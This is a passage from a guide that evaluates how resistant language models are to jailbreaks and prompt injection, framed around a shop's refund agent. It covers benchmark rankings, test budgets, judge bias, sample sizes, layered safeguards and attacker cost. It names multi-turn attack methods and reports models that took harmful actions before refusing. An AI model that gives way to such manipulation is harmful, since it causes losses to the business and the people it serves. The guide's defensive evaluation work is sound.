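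The developer then needs to write down exactly what the test will measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. The written definition therefore has to cover what counts as success, the range of goals the test samples from, and the attacker's resources and information. For the shop's first threat, an attack succeeds if the agent issues a refund on an order that the policy excludes. The goals could come from last year's disputed refunds. The attacker gets three chats of 20 turns and doesn't know the agent's instructions.

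### Drawing up a shortlist

Testing every available model would cost too much, so the developer first has to use public rankings to shortlist models. This works best if different rankings put the models in roughly the same order. For any two of the tests described earlier that have scores for at least three of the same models, the table below counts the pairs of models that both tests put in the same order.

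| Tests | Models in both | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's open-weight study and b3 | GPT-OSS 20B, GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 |
| The TEMPEST replication and b3 | Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-OSS 20B | 3 of 3 |
| Cisco's closed-model study and F5's ARS | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano | 3 of 3 |
| Cisco's closed-model study and the 2026 injection competition | Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 |
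| b3 and the 2026 injection competition | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 3 |
| b3 and the eight-challenge pushback test | Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 | 5 of 10 |
| Cisco's closed-model study and the eight-challenge pushback test | Claude 4.5, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 | 0 of 3 |

The Cisco figures are for multi-turn attacks, and in the last two rows "Claude 4.5" and "Grok 4.1" stand for the closest versions tested.

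The jailbreak and injection tests agree on 14 of 15 pairs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some models appear in several rows, some of the gaps are tiny, and three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. Other results also provide counterexamples. GPT-4.1-nano, for instance, ranks very differently on InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Still, a model that does badly in one of these tests will probably not do well in the others.

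The pushback test agrees with the others on only 5 of 13 pairs, which is no better than chance. Claude 4.5 accounts for six of the eight disagreements. It resisted jailbreaks and injections better than the other models in those rows but kept the smallest share of its correct answers. The shop's main threat is a customer who argues, so the shop needs to look at both kinds of ranking.

Most of these models now have successors. For newer ones, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) publishes results for 78 models. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding with GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% with GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. In a public challenge in November 2026, the success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Each attempt in that challenge was a single user message, so these rates look much lower than rates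 per conversation would. The shop's concern is refunds, not weapons, so the tracker's separate benchmarks for indirect prompt injection and sycophancy are more relevant to it.

Large differences between vendors have persisted in some newer models. According to F5 Labs (2026), the latest flagship models had similar average performance in July 2026, at roughly 38% to 53%, but their CASI security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. Public rankings can therefore rule out the weakest models, but they can't reliably choose between the strongest. Testing three to five candidates is manageable. A vendor's cheaper model is worth testing alongside its flagship, since GPT-5.4 Mini resisted multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.4 did.

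### Fixing everything except the model

*MT-JailBench* shows how much the other choices in a test can change a score. It ran five published multi-turn attacks against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, using 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Each attack ran with its original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, and again with a limit of 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. The results were scored by each attack's usual judge and again under a stricter rule that three judges had to agree. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs) for GPT-5.

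| Attack | Original budget, usual judge | Limited budget, usual judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

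Chain of Attack's attack success rate against the same model ranged from 11.3% to 81.1%. The limited budget lowered success rates most for the three attacks that normally backtrack or restart after a failure, so a rule about retries matters as much as a limit on turns. Foot-in-the-Door did almost as well on the limited budget as on the larger one, but most of its successes no longer counted when three judges had to agree. Its own judge counted more than twice as many successes for it as Chain of Attack's judge did, perhaps because its designers had fitted the judge to the attack.

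GPT-5 was the most resistant of the four models in all 20 combinations of attack, budget and judge, but the order of the others depended on the attack. GPT-4o did worse than Llama 3 8B against Crescendo and better against Foot-in-the-Door, whatever the budget or judge. Against Chain of Attack, GPT-5 led Llama 3 8B by 17 points with the limited budget but by only 2.6 points with the original one. If the budget is so generous that every model fails, the test hides the differences between them.

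The researchers also ran Crescendo and XTeaming against 21 models with a controlled budget and a single judge. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, so either attack is enough for a rough sorting, but not for a final choice between two candidates. Grok 4.1 Fast resisted Crescendo better than Gemini 3 Pro did, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 49.7% compared with 62.9%, but it resisted XTeaming worse, with 62.3% compared with 40.3%. With 159 behaviours, neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

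Using only the strongest attack doesn't solve this problem. A combination of Crescendo and XTeaming beat either attack alone on 19 of the 21 models, but plain Crescendo did better against the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The shop should run at least two attackers against every candidate and look at each model's worst result as well as its average.

An automated attacker can also fail in ways that make a model look stronger than it is. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B to write attacks because GPT-4 had refused about 85% of such requests. The attacker pursued five goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each combination of goal and model.

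In earlier trials of up to 30 turns, this attacker gradually abandoned its goal after about 15 turns and started to match the target's friendly tone. In the later turns it thanked the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley then capped the conversations at ten rounds and instructed the attacker not to copy the target's tone. The attacker still refused to write a message three times, always in conversations with Gemini. The paper describes this as three of Gemini's ten possible turns, but its figures imply about 41 rounds with Gemini, so the effect was probably small. In a test that didn't record the attacker's refusals, those rounds would have looked like successful defences. The shop allows 20 turns, so its testers should read some of the later ones to check that the attacker is still attacking.

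The three target models also served as judges. They scored every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete, usable help), and an attack counted as successful if at least two of them gave a reply a 4 or 5. Four of the 15 attacks succeeded, three of them on the first message. In the other 11 conversations, the scores settled towards refusal over successive rounds, a pattern that a single pass or fail for each conversation would have hidden. The attacker had trained on single-turn examples and may have been poor at long conversations, so this pattern doesn't show that long attacks are harmless.

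All three judges agreed on the four successes. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was flat or soft, but Owiredu-Ashley reports that in several other rounds, relying on one judge would have produced a wrong verdict. The shop can avoid much of this difficulty because its main outcome, whether the agent issued the refund, is on record. Bazinska and colleagues likewise avoided model judges in the game that produced b3's attacks, since players could have attacked the judge instead of the agent. A per-turn score would still be useful as a second measure, for example to show when the agent first offered to make an exception.

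The test should also hold the model's own settings constant, including temperature, which controls how much its replies vary. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of temperature and related settings, sampling 49 replies to each prompt under each combination. At all but the highest temperatures, an attack succeeded in a single reply about 20% of the time. But the chance of success in at least one of the 49 replies rose with temperature, because more prompts had a small chance of working. Temperature therefore matters most when attackers can retry, and the test should use the shop's production value.

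The same applies to reasoning mode, which halved Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn attack success rate, and to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Every candidate should get the same draft prompt, the same tools and the same limit on reply length. If the developer has refined the prompt on one candidate, that model has an advantage. It is fairer to start with a plain prompt and then allow each candidate the same amount of tuning.

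For attacks hidden in delivery notes, the shop could start with b3, which is free to download. Lakera recommends a trial run with two attacks per snapshot, which produces 300 outputs, to confirm that the software works. A full run on more than 30 models costs thousands of dollars, so a run on a few candidates should cost much less. But Bazinska and colleagues withheld their strongest attacks from the public version. The public attacks averaged a score of 0.18 across models, compared with 0.56 for the 210 attacks in the published ranking. The shop should therefore compare its candidates' scores with each other, not with the published scores. It can then add its own snapshots, with the attack inside a real order record.

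### Deciding how many conversations to run

A measured ASR is uncertain because the test covers only a sample of possible attacks. If $p$ is the measured rate and $n$ is the number of independent trials, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of $p$ by about

$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Conley and Chang use this formula in Cisco's study of closed models and count each attack as a trial. If the study's multi-turn attacks were spread evenly, each model faced about 466. For Claude Opus 4.5, with an ASR of 11.16%, that gives a half-width $h$ of about 2.9 percentage points.

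But those attacks took place in only about 97 conversations per model. Attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together, in which case they provide less information than the same number of separate conversations. If each conversation contains $m$ attacks whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

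Here $m$ is about 4.8. The half-width stays at 2.9 points with no correlation, when all 466 attacks count, and grows to about 6.3 points with perfect correlation, when only the 97 conversations count. The true value is somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from the published figures.

Eight models in Cisco's table had multi-turn ASRs between 7.89% and 16.20%. If each attack counts separately, the models at the two ends of that range clearly differ, but if only conversations count, no two of the eight can be told apart. The gap between GPT-5.4 (24.68%) and GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%) is large enough to distinguish them under either count.

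Another recent test gives some idea of how strong such correlations can be. In December 2026 Arena, the company behind the LMArena ranking, published a test of 15 open-weight models acting as agents. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each five times on every model, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five tries. For the weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the rates were 44.2% and 68.3%.

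If the five runs had been independent, MiniMax would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests, since $1-(1-0.442)^5 \approx 0.95$. The actual figure is much lower because some requests kept succeeding while others kept failing. Under the beta-binomial, a common statistical model for such data, the correlation between runs of the same request is about 0.53, so five runs give only about as much information as 1.6 independent trials. The shop will therefore learn more from trying 500 different disputes once each than from trying 100 disputes five times each, unless it specifically wants to know what repeated attempts achieve.

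Comparing two models takes more trials than measuring one. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% confident in any difference found, and to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ (statisticians call this 80% power). The number of independent conversations needed for each model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

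| Rates to tell apart | Independent conversations per model |
|---|---|
| 11% and 14% | about 1,900 |
| 11% and 16% | about 730 |
| 11% and 20% | about 250 |
| 11% and 25% | about 115 |

The TEMPEST replication cost $2.40 per goal. At that price, 1,900 conversations would cost about $4,600 per model, and 250 would cost $600. Before testing, the developer should decide the smallest difference that would change the choice of model. If the shop would accept a rate of 14% instead of 11% to get a cheaper model, it has no reason to pay for a test that can distinguish the two rates.

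Giving every candidate the same goals can reduce the number of goals needed, because the developer can then compare the models goal by goal. If two models with failure rates of 11% and 14% had different outcomes on only 10% of the goals, about 870 goals would be enough instead of 1,900. The reduction depends on how often the models fail on the same goals, which the developer can estimate with a pilot run.

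Very small tests can easily mislead. In *ADVERSA*, attacks succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and one of five with GPT-5.2, which reverses the models' order in Cisco's study. But the 95% confidence interval for two successes in five conversations is 5% to 85%, and Owiredu-Ashley warns against treating any of these rates as a stable property of a model. Even a perfect score is reliable only with enough conversations. If a candidate resists all of 100 independent attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

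### Signs of a bad test

Running more conversations reduces random error but does not fix a flawed test design. The following signs are reasons to distrust a test, whether it comes from a vendor or from the developer's own team.

- Nobody has checked the judge on each model separately. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge recognises a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, the measured rate will average $t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$. Take two models that both fail 11% of the time and a judge that recognises 90% of real successes. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of one model's safe replies and 5% of the other's, the measured rates will be about 11% and 14%, even though the models are equally resistant. Conley and Chang did not recheck the labels in Cisco's data. The shop's staff could label a sample of conversations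 from each candidate and compare their verdicts with the judge's.

- The attacks were tuned to one candidate. Fixed attacks transfer poorly between models, as the replays in *Adaptive Adversaries* showed, so a set collected on one model will make that model look worst. Bazinska and colleagues checked for this by leaving out, for each model, the attacks that players had developed against it. The b3 ranking did not change.

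- Some of the goals are not really failures. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that one simply asked how adult websites' subscriptions work. Of the ten prompts about political activity, they judged only one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. The shop would make the same mistake if it counted a refund that its own policy allows.

- The models or attacks had different numbers of tries. In one published comparison, a method with a reported ASR of 89% could pick the best of 392 replies, while its rival, at 31%, got one. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time.

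- Only the final reply counts. According to 凤凰网, in 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, a model ended by refusing but had already taken an action. A refund agent could likewise issue the money and then apologise for being unable to help, so the test has to examine the record of tool calls as well as the text.

- There are no harmless conversations for comparison. Without them, over-refusal goes unnoticed. Artificial Analysis matches its harmful requests with harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. The shop likewise needs genuine refund requests of the same kinds as the fraudulent ones, including some from customers who are rude, confused or persistent but entitled to their money.

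## What a model's score implies for the application built on it

An attack success rate (ASR) in a ranking usually describes one try against one model. A developer who uses it to estimate an application's risk has to account for how many tries an attacker gets and for everything between a bad reply and an actual loss.

### From one try to many

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn ASR in Cisco's study of closed models, at 2.19%. Under the formula given earlier for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, its chance of failing at least once is about 20% over 10 independent tries, 67% over 50 and 89% over 100. Repetition also narrows the relative gap between models. GPT-5.2's single-turn rate, 4.74%, is more than twice Claude Opus 4.5's, but its chance of failing at least once over 50 tries is 91%, about 1.4 times as high.

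The formula usually overstates the risk because it assumes that tries are independent, and real tries are not. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. One try succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 tries produced at least one success 78.6% of the time. The formula predicts almost 100% for 200 tries and reaches 78.6% after only about eight.

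Attackers repeat themselves, but repeating a weak attack doesn't make each attempt more likely to work. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) planted the same unwanted tool call in a small open model's input with different wordings. One wording worked in 50% of samples and another in 4%. The rates are rough because each wording had only 24 samples, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

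Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. Gray Swan's public tracker lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8% per attempt. At that rate, anyone who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded, although the average participant made more than 1,200 attempts. Many of the others probably gave up early, but skill must also have played a part, because those who succeeded averaged 133 successes each.

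*Adaptive Adversaries* showed that an attack success rate measured on first tries underestimates how often an attacker who adapts will succeed. Once one attacker finds an attack, they can also share it with others.

How much the correlation between tries matters depends on the kind of loss. If $p$ is the average success rate over all tries, the expected number of successes in $k$ tries is $kp$, whether or not the tries are independent. Fifty tries at 2.19% produce 1.1 successes on average. For an application that loses money with every success, $kp$ is therefore the relevant figure. When the first success does all the damage, as with a leaked password, the chance of at least one success matters instead, and it depends on the correlation.

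A larger error can come from using a $p$ measured on a different task with different instructions, which may be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an agent running on Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. None of 6,000 attempts worked, though a success rate of 2.19% per attempt would have produced about 130 successes. According to VentureBeat, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against the same model when it operated a computer, and none of 200 succeeded in a constrained coding environment. The email agent also had instructions never to reveal credentials because of an email, and Google suspended its account for receiving too many messages.

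### Between a bad reply and a loss

Suppose the model does what the attacker wants. Several things can still prevent a loss. For a single try,

$$P(\text{loss}) = p \cdot g \cdot t \cdot h$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model gives way under the application's own instructions, $g$ is the chance that the guardrails miss it, $t$ is the chance that the tool's permissions allow the action, and $h$ is the chance that a person approves it. Each factor assumes that the earlier ones have already failed. If the application has no such layer, its factor is 1.

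A customer might ask the shop's agent for a $300 refund that the policy excludes. If the model agrees in 11% of such chats, a guardrail misses 30% of those cases, and staff wrongly approve 5% of the requests that reach them, the chance of a loss is 0.11 × 0.30 × 0.05, or about 0.17% per chat. A $150 refund needs no staff approval, so the chance rises to 3.3%.

Rate limits and account bans reduce the number of tries an attacker gets but don't change the chance that each one succeeds. They do little against an attacker who can open new accounts, unless the shop ties the limit to something harder to replace, such as a payment card.

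Permissions have an advantage over the other layers because an attacker can't argue with them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* assumes that the model will sometimes obey the attacker. It surrounds the model with fixed policy checks, human approval and taint tracking, which marks data from untrusted sources so that the software can block actions that depend on it. If the payment software rejects every refund above a set amount, $t$ is zero for those refunds, whatever the model outputs. Human approval is less certain because staff who see only the agent's summary of a dispute may be reading the attacker's version, so they need to see the order record itself.

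The value of $p$ must come from a test that follows the task to the end. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* criticises b3 and similar benchmarks for grading only the model's next tool call. The harmful call may come three steps later or go through a different tool. The objection is sound, although Snyk sells security software and was introducing its own test.

Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do, but an ordinary attack success rate (ASR) counts a swear word and a working weapon design equally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they apply and how easy they are to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Software companies already grade security flaws in a similar way.

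### How much the layers change

Several sources report figures for the same models with and without extra layers of defence. VentureBeat's later article covers Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 and Meta's tests of its guardrail software, LlamaFirewall. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) ran 2,200 attacks on a research agent. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted hostile instructions in the files and program output that agents read during long computing tasks. It tested defences on five models, most of them small or older, using tasks where attacks had worked especially well.

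| What the testers attacked | Layer added | ASR without | ASR with | ASR divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 in a browser | Anthropic's product safeguards | 31.5% | 0.5% | 63 |
| Agents on a public benchmark | LlamaFirewall | 17.6% | 1.75% | 10 |
| Research agent | Prompt rules and a guard model | 24.0% | 3.7% | 6.5 |
| Five models on vulnerable tasks | Instructions to resist injection | 58.2% | 14.3% | 4.1 |
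| Opus 4.8 writing code | Anthropic's safeguards | 7.03% | 2.09% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer, 200 tries | Anthropic's safeguards | 78.6% | 57.1% | 1.4 |
| Five models on vulnerable tasks | Llama Guard or Qwen Guard | 58.2% | 44% | 1.3 |

Changing the model had effects of a similar size. Without safeguards, the browser attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Switching to Opus 4.8 cut that rate by a factor of 1.6, and switching to Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on sale at the time, would have cut it by a factor of 8.6, to 5.9%. But Opus 4.8 with safeguards did much better than Mythos Preview without them. In *INFUSE*, attack success rates against undefended models ranged from 8.4% to 41.9%, a factor of five. That range excludes Sonnet 4.6, whose 3.2% came from runs that a spending cap cut short.

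The largest reductions come from companies testing their own products, and LlamaFirewall's was measured on a fixed public benchmark. Safeguards also helped much less against 200 tries on Opus 4.6 than the single-try results for Opus 4.8 suggest. The two tests also used different models and tasks, so the number of tries may not be the only reason. A developer should still ask how well a safeguard works against as many tries as the application allows.

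The evidence conflicts on whether instructions or guardrails work better. Nguyen and colleagues found that instructions cut the attack success rate by 44 points, while guard models cut it by only 14. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) found that its guardrail raised the scores of all six models, by 2.8 to 7.7 points, and beat added instructions every time. The gap between the guardrail and added instructions was 5.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models tested.

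The difference between the two kinds of guardrail probably explains much of this. Nguyen and colleagues used classifiers built to recognise harmful chat, which may not flag a planted instruction to upload a file. *GuardianAgentBench* used a guardrail that steps in when the agent acts. This guardrail rescued 30 of 151 scenarios that had failed and wrongly blocked only 2 of 429 that had passed. The models also differ, and *GuardianAgentBench* found that instructions help weaker models more. The paragraph added in *Adaptive Adversaries* likewise helped Gemini 2.5 Pro far more than the other two models.

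Instructions can also change how well an agent does its job. In *INFUSE*, task completion under attack rose by 42 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 17 for Gemma 3 12B. A developer therefore can't copy a defensive prompt from one model to another without retesting.

Even the software that connects a model to its tools affects whether attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in a simple test agent and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 22% worked again. Some attacks would probably have failed even if rerun in the original agent, because the researchers had selected attacks that succeeded once. But the drop is large enough to make a published attack success rate a poor estimate for an agent built on different software.

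### Why layers fail together

A developer with two layers may be tempted to multiply their failure rates. This works only if the layers fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that see the same input:

$$p_{12} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of attacks that each layer lets through, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer lets through 10%, two independent layers together let through 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they let through 5.5%, so the second layer still helps, but much less than an independent one would.

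Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two small, old open models and attacked them with software that knew which defence it faced. Where the results were precise enough to compare, the full set of safeguards let through more attacks than measurements of each safeguard alone predicted. A large part of the overlap in what the safeguards missed arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the defence.

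Of the seven safeguards, only a guard model made a large difference. It cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the others barely changed it. A different automated attacker, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time, so a developer who had tested with only the first attacker would have underestimated the risk sixfold.

False alarms also add up. The seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. Few developers would deploy all seven, but each layer they add has the same effect on a smaller scale. It is better to attack and measure the finished application than to calculate its ASR from its parts.

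### Measuring resistance by the attacker's cost

FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an expert. In late June and July 2026, they sent these to each model with requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks.

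An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these five domains. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain, then tested the promising ones on 24 more, and used the full set only for attacks that passed both rounds.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
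|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above roughly $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above roughly $14,000 |

The average cost is the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For the two models where it found none, the figure is a statistical lower bound. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. The bound is the same for both models, so it can't show which is more resistant.

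A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the researchers also estimate the cost for someone who stops at the first:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per query} \times \text{attacks tried} \times \text{queries per attack}$$

This attacker screens each candidate on 8 requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100. The estimate also counts a group of near-identical jailbreaks as fewer than it contains, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas. The average cost can differ widely from the estimated cost of the first jailbreak. For cyber attacks with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports an average of $24 and an estimate of $206 for the first jailbreak. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

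How weak Grok and Gemini are also depends on the domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons against any of the four models.

FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The most important limit is that the test leaves out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's replies. Some of the tested attacks included follow-up messages, but these were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because they cost more to run, and acknowledge that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. The $14,000 figure therefore doesn't measure what an adaptive attacker would pay to break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

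The cost also depends on what the vendor charges. If two models are jailbroken equally often but one costs twice as much per query, the measure makes the more expensive one look twice as hard to break. The measure leaves out the attacker's time and the risk of a ban, and is calculated as if the attacker already had FAR.AI's software. The automated judges missed about 24% of real successes in a check against human labels, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than reported.

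The security firm Fabraix ran a similar test, measuring what an automated attacker spent to break agents built on cheap models. *Claude Haiku 4.5 Costs $10.21 to Breach, 10x Harder Than Rivals*, an article by Smith labelled as AI-generated, reports an average of $10.21 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $1.15 for GPT-5.4 Nano. If the shop's agent were about as hard to break, a $200 refund would repay the attacker many times over with either model. If the agent could give away only a $5 voucher, it would be worth attacking if it ran on Nano but not if it ran on Haiku.

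What attackers want also determines whether they go elsewhere. An attacker who is refused weapons advice can try another company's model, but one who wants the shop's money has to get it from the shop's agent.

### Products that use more than one model

Many products send some requests to a second model, for example to save money on easy questions or to keep working during an outage. Suppose a share $w$ of conversations goes to the second model. If the two models' ASRs are $p_A$ and $p_B$, a random conversation has an ASR of

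$$(1-w)\,p_A + w\,p_B$$

Suppose the shop sends 90% of chats to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a multi-turn ASR of 11.16% in Cisco's study, and the rest to Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, which had one of 88.30%. The weighted average is 18.9%, but an attacker who opens ten chats has a 65% chance of reaching Grok at least once. An attacker who works out that the switch happens on busy evenings can reach Grok every time, which leaves the shop as exposed to that attacker as if it used only Grok.

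Switching models during a conversation may be worse. When the first model takes over again, it receives the second model's replies as its own, and Nam and colleagues found that planted replies of that kind can sway a model. An attacker can also practice on the weaker model. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of successful attacks on agents also work on other models.

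Some vendors switch models when a request looks suspicious. Claude Fable 5 hands requests that its safeguards flag to the older Opus 4.8. In a test of agents described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks. These figures measure capability, but security scores also combine the results of both models. Attackers trigger the safeguards more often than ordinary users do, so the fallback model's resistance to manipulation may matter more than its share of traffic suggests.

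It can also be unclear which model failed. When a researcher shared what looked like dangerous output from Fable 5, Anthropic found that some of it had come from elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek. The source matters when ranking models, but an application's owner is responsible for whatever the product writes, regardless of which model wrote it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study mentioned earlier, tested Fable 5, its successor and Opus 4.8 on the same 7,826 harmful requests. A developer whose product switches models should likewise test each one, then force the switch and test the combination. If the fallback model is too weak, the shop can remove its access to the refund tool and still let it answer questions about deliveries.

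### Vendor filters and open weights

Closed models usually come with their vendor's filters. Open-weight models usually have none when downloaded, but a company that hosts one may add its own. CL Security Labs, a small and little-known testing group, reports an attack success rate of 0% for a 405-billion-parameter model on one company's shared service and 26.6% on a dedicated endpoint. This result needs confirmation, but developers can easily check for the same effect by running a few tests on the exact service they plan to use.

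Open models have caught up on capability faster than on security. In August 2026, F5 ranked the open-weight GLM-5.2 fourth of 31 models for capability and 24th on its CASI security score. One exception is Qwen3.5-397B, for which CL Security Labs measured a failure rate of 1.9%, the lowest of any model it tested without a host's filters.

The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers there and at FAR.AI could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. That is a serious problem when criminals run the models themselves. It matters less to the shop, because a customer typing into a chat window can't alter the model behind it. But an attacker could download the same model and practise on it without risking a ban.

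A closed model's score can depend on safeguards that an application built on it lacks. The safeguards that cut the browser attack success rate of Opus 4.8 to 0.5% belong to Anthropic's finished products, and VentureBeat notes that developers who use the model through the API don't get them. For a browser agent built through the API, the 31.5% figure is the appropriate starting point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards, so a score for one does not carry over to the other.

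Fable 5.1's extra safeguards cover areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Such filters are not designed to stop a polite customer from getting a refund that the shop's policy excludes. A closed model's built-in filters therefore protect the refund agent much less than you might expect from the model's ranking on dangerous content.

### A better model or a lower refund limit

Suppose the shop has two candidate models. One grants a determined customer an improper refund in 25% of chats, and the other does so in 11%. These rates are close to the multi-turn attack success rates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in Cisco's study, but they are only placeholders for the rates the shop's own test would produce. The customer disputes one $200 order and has three chats. The shop could switch to the better model, or keep the weaker one and lower the amount the agent can refund without staff approval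 from $200 to $50.

If the chats are independent and staff reject every improper claim that reaches them, the average loss per determined customer is:

| | $200 limit | $50 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model that gives way in 25% of chats | $116 | $29 |
| Model that gives way in 11% of chats | $59 | $15 |

The better model roughly halves the average loss, and the lower limit cuts it to a quarter. With 20 chats instead of three, manipulation would succeed at least once 99.7% of the time against the weaker model and 90% of the time against the better one. The better model would then barely reduce the average loss, while the lower limit would still cut it by three-quarters. Allowing only one chat per order would reduce the weaker model's average loss to $50, less than the better model's loss over three chats.

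The refund limit has to apply to the whole order. If it applies to each refund, a customer can talk the agent into four refunds of $50.

A lower limit also adds staff reviews. With 20 determined customers a month, the better model saves about $1,130 and the lower limit about $1,730. If each review costs $5, the lower limit saves more only if it adds fewer than about 120 reviews a month. A shop with many honest refund requests between $50 and $200 would quickly exceed that, and those customers would wait longer for their money.

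The refund limit doesn't address the other threats the shop faces. To protect customers' addresses, the shop can restrict the lookup tool to the orders of whoever is logged in. An outsider's email then can't make the agent fetch someone else's details, whichever model it uses. Permissions can't stop a prankster from getting an offensive reply, because the reply itself does the damage. Only the model and an output filter can prevent that, so the model's own resistance matters most for this threat.

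## Weighing resistance against capability, cost and latency

The more resistant of two models may cost more, respond more slowly or turn away honest customers more often. The developer then has to decide how much of these drawbacks to accept for fewer successful attacks. Public evidence clearly shows that price and capability influence which models companies choose, but it includes very little about security.

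### What developers say they want

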